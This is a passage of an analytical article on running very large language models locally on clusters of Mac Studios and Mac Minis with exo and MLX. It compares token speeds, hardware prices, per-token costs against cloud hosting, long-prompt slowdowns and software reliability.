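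AI Engineer reports no measured speed for this run. The text appeared on screen in bursts, which Cheema blamed on the Wi-Fi connection between the cluster and his laptop. He estimated about 20 tokens per second for a very large model on such a cluster, and said cloud service users would probably expect about 50. A smaller Qwen 3.5 model, running on two of the four Macs, showed about 77 tokens per second.

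In August, Apple (2026) promoted clusters itself when it announced a Mac Studio with a new M5 Ultra chip, advertising that four of them run models up to three times as fast as one. Apple doesn't name the model behind this figure, but given Geerling's results, it was probably a dense one. The M5 Ultra reads 1,200 GB per second from memory, about 50% more than the M3 Ultra, and has new circuits for the multiplications that make up most of the work in prefill.

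Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (October 2026) tests the new machines. On a single Mac, the M5 Ultra generated answers 1.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra and processed prompts, the phase where Macs had been weakest, up to 4.6 times as fast.

Apple also ran Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. At 4 bits it takes up about 493 GB, which leaves too little room for anything else on a 512 GB Mac. Four M5 Ultras generated more than 36 tokens per second with a context of 8,192 tokens. Apple measured this with its own MLX benchmark program rather than exo, so the result demonstrates Apple's hardware and software, not Exo Labs' product.

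The result also suggests that memory bandwidth is no longer the main obstacle. Muse Spark Open requires reading about 25 GB per token, including scaling factors, which four M5 Ultras can do in a little over 5 milliseconds. At 36 tokens per second, each token takes nearly 28 milliseconds. The remaining 22 or so milliseconds are close to the fixed time per token in Geerling's tests, although they include some time reading the key-value cache for the long context. Reducing the software overhead could therefore speed up a cluster like this a great deal, while faster memory would help little.

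Since MLX can now split a model across Macs without exo, Exo Labs' main advantage is convenience. With Apple's tools, the user must install the software on every Mac, generate a file describing the cluster and start the model from the command line. Exo finds the machines automatically and offers a graphical interface. Apple may soon compete on convenience too. AppleInsider's *Apple's 'Harbor' app will make running local AI across multiple Macs trivial* (2026) reported in November that the company is developing an app, currently called Harbor, that turns several Macs into a private AI server.

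## What the hardware cost and how the demonstrations were received

Apple supplied Cheema and the reviewers with the Mac Studios for the best-known tests. One of these clusters would otherwise have cost about $16,000 to $40,000.

In late 2024, the M4 Pro Mac Mini started at $1,399, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple's redesigned M4, M4 Pro-powered Mac Mini*. Apple charged $600 more for 64 GB of memory and $200 more for the faster version of the chip. Exo Labs didn't say which version it used, so its eight Minis cost between $15,992 and $17,592. Gruber put Cheema's two Mac Studios at over $20,000, which is slightly high if they had the smallest drives, since each cost $9,499 with 1 TB of storage, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Geerling prices his two larger machines at $11,699 each and his two smaller ones at $8,099 each, for a total of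 $39,596. About $6,400 of that was for larger drives, which a buyer could have done without.

The last row of the table gives a result for a single Mac Studio running DeepSeek V3 without exo, taken from Hardware Corner's *How Fast is Mac Studio M3 Ultra Running the New DeepSeek V3*.

| Hardware | Model | Price | Decode speed | Price per token per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight M4 Pro Mac Minis, 64 GB each | DeepSeek V3, 4-bit | $15,992 to $17,592 | 5.37 tokens/s | about $3,000 to $3,300 |
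| Two M3 Ultra Mac Studios, 512 GB each | DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | over $20,000 | 11 tokens/s | over $1,800 |
| Four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, 1.5 TB in all | Kimi K2 Thinking, 4-bit | $39,596 | 28.3 tokens/s | about $1,400 |
| One M3 Ultra Mac Studio, 512 GB | DeepSeek V3, 4-bit | $9,499 | 21.1 tokens/s | about $450 |

The cluster speeds were reported without prompt lengths, and the single Mac's speed was measured with a prompt of only 69 tokens. Even so, one large Mac is clearly much better value than several, provided the model fits. In Geerling's own tests with DeepSeek V3.1, three more Macs added 11.4 tokens per second and cost another $27,897, or about $2,450 for each extra token per second. Earlier in 2025, he had dismissed the Minis in *I clustered four Framework Mainboards to test huge LLMs*, where he recommended a cluster of eight to anyone who just wanted to waste money.

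Lobsterpack quotes a Reddit user's summary that buyers pay "$1,000 for each token/second". That rate fits only one of the user's three examples, a $300,000 server with eight Nvidia B100 chips. The user lists four Mac Studios at $40,000 and 25 tokens per second, which is $1,600 for each token per second.

VentureBeat put the price of Exo's November 2024 cluster at around $5,000, but four Mac Minis at $599 each and a MacBook Pro at $1,599 come to $3,995. The $599 Mini also has the plain M4 chip, not the M4 Pro that heise reported for the Nemotron demonstration. Four M4 Pro Minis cost at least $5,596 in the United States, or $7,996 with 64 GB of memory each, not including the MacBook.

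Memory has become far more expensive since then. Apple withdrew the 512 GB Mac Studio in March 2026 during a memory shortage. The new M5 Ultra version, on sale since the autumn, starts at $22,299, TechRadar reports. Daring Fireball's *Memory and Storage Configurations and Pricing for the New Mac Minis* (2026) lists a 64 GB Mac Mini at $2,700 or more, up from $1,999. By the same price list, four M5 Ultras with 256 GB and the faster version of the chip cost about $43,200. If Apple used that configuration to run Muse Spark Open at 36 tokens per second, the price was $1,200 per token per second, not much lower than for Geerling's cluster a year earlier.

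### What a million tokens costs

If Geerling's cluster ran Kimi K2 Thinking continuously for three years at 28.3 tokens per second, it would generate about 2.7 billion tokens, and the hardware would cost $14.79 per million. Weinbach measured a peak of less than 450 watts on an identical cluster, so the 9.8 hours needed to generate a million tokens would use about 4.4 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about 66 cents per million tokens.

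OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, offers the same model at $2.50 per million output tokens and $0.60 per million prompt tokens. LLM Reference lists the same prices for Fireworks AI and for Google's and Amazon's cloud services. The Macs therefore cost about six times as much per output token, even if they run continuously. The $39,596 would buy 15.8 billion tokens of hosted output, which the cluster would need nearly 18 years to generate.

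Long prompts narrow the gap somewhat. With eight prompt tokens for every output token, the hosted price rises to $7.30 per million output tokens. But the cluster also needs time for prefill, which the calculation above leaves out, so its cost would rise too.

Idle time matters much more. Someone who runs the cluster for two hours a day gets 223 million tokens in three years, at about $177 per million. A hosting company would charge about $560 for the same output. Selling the machines afterwards would recover part of the money. Lobsterpack expects used Mac Minis to sell for 60 to 70 per cent of their purchase price. Even if the Mac Studios sold for 60 per cent after three years of continuous use, the net hardware cost would be $5.92 per million tokens.

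Serving several requests at once lowers the hardware cost per token. To match $2.50 per million tokens, the cluster would have to generate about 167 tokens per second in total. oMLX's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* reports that one M3 Ultra generated 9.4 tokens per second for a single request and 16.1 in total for four at once, 1.7 times as many. The same gain would reduce the cluster's hardware cost to about $8.70 per million. Kimi might gain less than this dense model, because different requests use different experts and the Macs would have to read more parameters.

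Data centres gain far more from sharing hardware among users. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* estimates the cost of running later Kimi models of the same size on Nvidia's H200 chips. For a large company that owns the chips, the estimate is $0.32 per million tokens, prompt and output combined, when each user gets 24 tokens per second and prompts are eight times as long as answers. Faster service costs more because fewer users can share a chip. In a separate test with shorter prompts, SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $1.15 for 54 tokens per second per user and $2.14 for 88.

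Running Kimi locally is much cheaper for people who already own the Macs. Weinbach wouldn't buy four Mac Studios to run it for himself, but he points out that a production house or engineering team may already have them. Such a team would pay only for electricity, which at 66 cents per million tokens is well below the hosted price. However, the Macs would need unusually large amounts of memory and could not be in use for other work when somebody wanted an answer.

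### Praise from the press, and Gruber's claim

When exo appeared in July 2024, commenters on Hacker News argued about whether running models at home made sense. Several saw little point because cloud services were so cheap and so much faster. Others cared more about privacy or about keeping access if a service shut down. One wanted to give a model a digital journal covering a whole life, but only on a machine at home. Another compared home AI to amateur astronomy, which can be satisfying even though the equipment never produces professional results. Commenters also complained that exo claimed to support almost any device but had been developed mainly on Macs, and that its makers had published no speeds for example set-ups. Cheema replied that the software was experimental and that he hadn't expected so much attention so soon.

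The press was more enthusiastic. VentureBeat wrote that Exo's $5,000 cluster cost far less than a single Nvidia H100, which sold for $25,000 to $30,000, and recommended the approach to companies concerned about privacy or cost. But the Qwen model in that demonstration has only 32 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 16 GB of memory and fits on one gaming graphics card, so a buyer would have needed neither an H100 nor a cluster to run it.

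Engadget was impressed that the four-Mac Kimi cluster drew less power than the 575-watt rating of a single RTX 5090 gaming card. Low power draw is an advantage in a home or office, where a server drawing several kilowatts would be noisy and might need its own circuit. A busy server may still use no more energy per token than the cluster.

In March 2025, Gruber wrote that, to his knowledge, nothing else could run the full DeepSeek R1 for anywhere near $20,000, but a much cheaper way had been described seven weeks earlier. PC Gamer's *Today I learned I can run my very own DeepSeek R1 chatbot* reports on a $6,000 PC designed by Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face. It has two AMD server processors, 768 GB of ordinary memory and no graphics card. Carrigan spread the memory over 24 channels to get enough bandwidth, and reported 6 to 8 tokens per second with R1 at 8 bits,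 the same precision as on Cheema's Macs.

Cheema's pair of Mac Studios was faster than Carrigan's PC but cost more than three times as much. Carrigan's PC cost $750 to $1,000 per token per second, about half as much as the Macs. Buyers who could accept a 4-bit version had other options under $20,000. Willison, in *Run DeepSeek R1 or V3 with MLX Distributed*, priced three older Mac Studios with enough memory for that version at $16,797. Hardware Corner calculated that 17 second-hand RTX 3090 cards, at about $13,000, would have just enough memory for it, though few people would want to deal with the wiring or heat. Gruber could fairly have called two Mac Studios the fastest quiet desktop machines for running R1 at 8 bits, but they weren't the only affordable ones.

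### Slow answers to long prompts

Headline speeds usually come from short prompts. For example, according to Lobsterpack, Fioravanti ran the 8-bit R1 on two M3 Ultras at 18.6 tokens per second with a 442-token context, but the speed fell to 6.4 with 13,140 tokens. At 16,000 tokens the Macs ran out of memory.

Lobsterpack includes these results in a review of exo but doesn't say whether Fioravanti used it. Exo is unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because a single Mac slows down in the same way without it. Hardware Corner reports that the 4-bit DeepSeek V3, run with MLX on one M3 Ultra, slowed from 21.1 tokens per second at 69 tokens of context to 5.8 at 15,777.

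A long context slows decode because the Mac has to read the whole key-value cache for each new token, but DeepSeek's compressed cache should be too small to cause this much slowdown. Based on the dimensions in DeepSeek's technical report, the cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, or 1.1 GB for the longest prompt in the test. An M3 Ultra can read that in less than 2 milliseconds, yet the time per token rose by about 125 milliseconds.

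Memory use peaked at 466 GB, roughly 60 GB more than the 4-bit R1 took up in Dave Lee's test, possibly because MLX was storing the cache uncompressed. Reading an extra 60 GB for each token would account for 73 of the 125 milliseconds, so much of the slowdown may have been a software problem that later versions could fix. Apple's 2026 result of 36 tokens per second at 8,192 tokens of context is encouraging, although it comes from newer Macs and a different model.

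The wait before the answer is worse. The Mac in Hardware Corner's test took 227 seconds to process the 15,777-token prompt. SomeOddCodeGuy reported a similar wait in *M3 Ultra Mac Studio 512GB prompt and write speeds for Deepseek V3*, using llama.cpp and a 12,700-token context. The Mac took 210 seconds to process the context and another 51 seconds to write 342 tokens, an average of only 1.3 tokens per second over the whole request.

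According to AI Engineer, Cheema answers that good software doesn't process the same text twice. For example, a coding assistant sends the same long instructions with every request, so the computer can keep their key-value cache and process only the new text. This doesn't help with a document that the model hasn't processed before.

### Letting an Nvidia machine read the prompt

For new documents, Exo Labs proposed adding an Nvidia DGX Spark, which is faster than the Mac at prefill, the step that processes the prompt. The Spark sends the resulting key-value cache over 10-gigabit Ethernet to the Mac, which writes the answer. It sends each layer's cache while still working on later layers, so the transfer adds almost no delay if the prompt is long enough. Exo Labs estimates that for Llama 70B, this requires a prompt of more than 5,000 tokens.

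With Llama 3.1 8B and an 8,192-token prompt, the Mac took 6.42 seconds alone and 2.32 seconds with the Spark, a 2.8-fold speed-up. The post's title gives the speed-up as "4x", but only the prefill phase comes close to that.

The result depends heavily on the answer being only 32 tokens long. At the Mac's measured speed, a 500-token answer would take 13.3 seconds to write with or without the Spark. Adding the Spark would cut the total time from 18.9 to 14.8 seconds, a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

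Larger models are also harder to run this way because the Spark needs its own copy of the parameters to process the prompt, and it has 128 GB of memory. That is plenty for an 8-billion-parameter model, but even the 4-bit DeepSeek V3 would need at least three Sparks, at about $4,000 each. Exo's test therefore doesn't show that the method works for the very large models in its other demonstrations.

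Cheema tried the pairing live at his 2026 talk, with a MacBook in place of the Mac Studio. Wi-Fi errors interrupted the first attempts. In the end, the MacBook took about 7 seconds on its own to process and summarise a scientific paper, and 4.8 seconds with the Spark, which is 1.46 times as fast. Apple's M5 Ultra may be simpler, since it makes prefill up to 4.6 times as fast without a second machine.

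### Crashes and a long silence

Geerling wrote that the Macs "performed great... when they performed." He was testing prerelease software, and the developers fixed many bugs along the way, but he had to restart the whole cluster so often that he was glad to have a script for it. Exo wasn't the only source of trouble, since two Macs also crashed when he ran a standard scientific benchmark over Thunderbolt without RDMA. He also found a group of Macs harder to manage than a group of Linux machines, partly because he couldn't install a macOS upgrade remotely from the command line.

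Lobsterpack went through about a dozen Reddit discussions and found that most people considered exo good for demonstrations but not for daily use. One owner of two M3 Ultras got it working only occasionally and never managed to run the 8-bit R1. Others preferred llama.cpp, which is slower across several Macs but easier to set up. Some of these complaints date from before exo 1.0, and people with a working cluster have less reason to post, so the complaints can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They do match Geerling's experience, however. Lobsterpack's author, who sets up AI systems for small businesses, decided not to install exo for clients yet.

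When Geerling tried exo on four AMD-based computers in 2025, he ran into long-unresolved problems, concluded that it "seems unmaintained" and gave up. Exo Labs was in fact developing version 1.0 privately. Geerling welcomed the release in December and its permissive licence, but he still had "trust issues" because the developers had disappeared for a while. He guessed that they had been secretive because they were working closely with Apple, and said that he disliked such secrecy in any open-source project.

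Exo's months of silence matter in practice to someone who has spent $40,000 on a cluster, because they depend on its developers to support new models and keep up with macOS updates. Others could take over the code under its open licence, and owners could fall back on llama.cpp and Apple's own tools, but neither option would have given Geerling's readers working RDMA support in exo during those months.

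### What Cheema himself recommends

In 2026, Cheema's own cluster was still mostly idle, although it could handle a growing number of tasks, and he relied on Anthropic's Opus and other cloud models. He would recommend buying such a cluster mainly to people who want to experiment, and thought a consumer product was about two years away.

He suggested that a single user could use the idle time by running several AI agents at once, or by asking for ten answers and having another program choose the best. Either would give the Macs several requests to process together, as in a data centre. He also imagined an assistant that worked around the clock because its owner no longer paid by the token. These were plans, and he gave no measurements of such a system on his Macs.

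Cheema was also sceptical of other people's demonstrations. He warned that a demonstration on a cluster of Raspberry Pis, tiny hobby computers, can make a good headline while hiding severe quantisation and very slow prefill. Similarly, someone who claims to run Kimi on a MacBook may have reduced the number of experts the model uses for each token, which makes it faster but worsens its answers. Exo Labs planned a public benchmark site that would report answer quality, prefill time and energy use as well as decode speed.

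His most optimistic forecast was that better models and software could make a machine costing about $5,000 faster than $40,000 of Mac Studios within eighteen months. Memory prices have made that harder. In November 2026, the cheapest M5 Ultra Mac Studio, with 96 GB of memory, cost $5,499.
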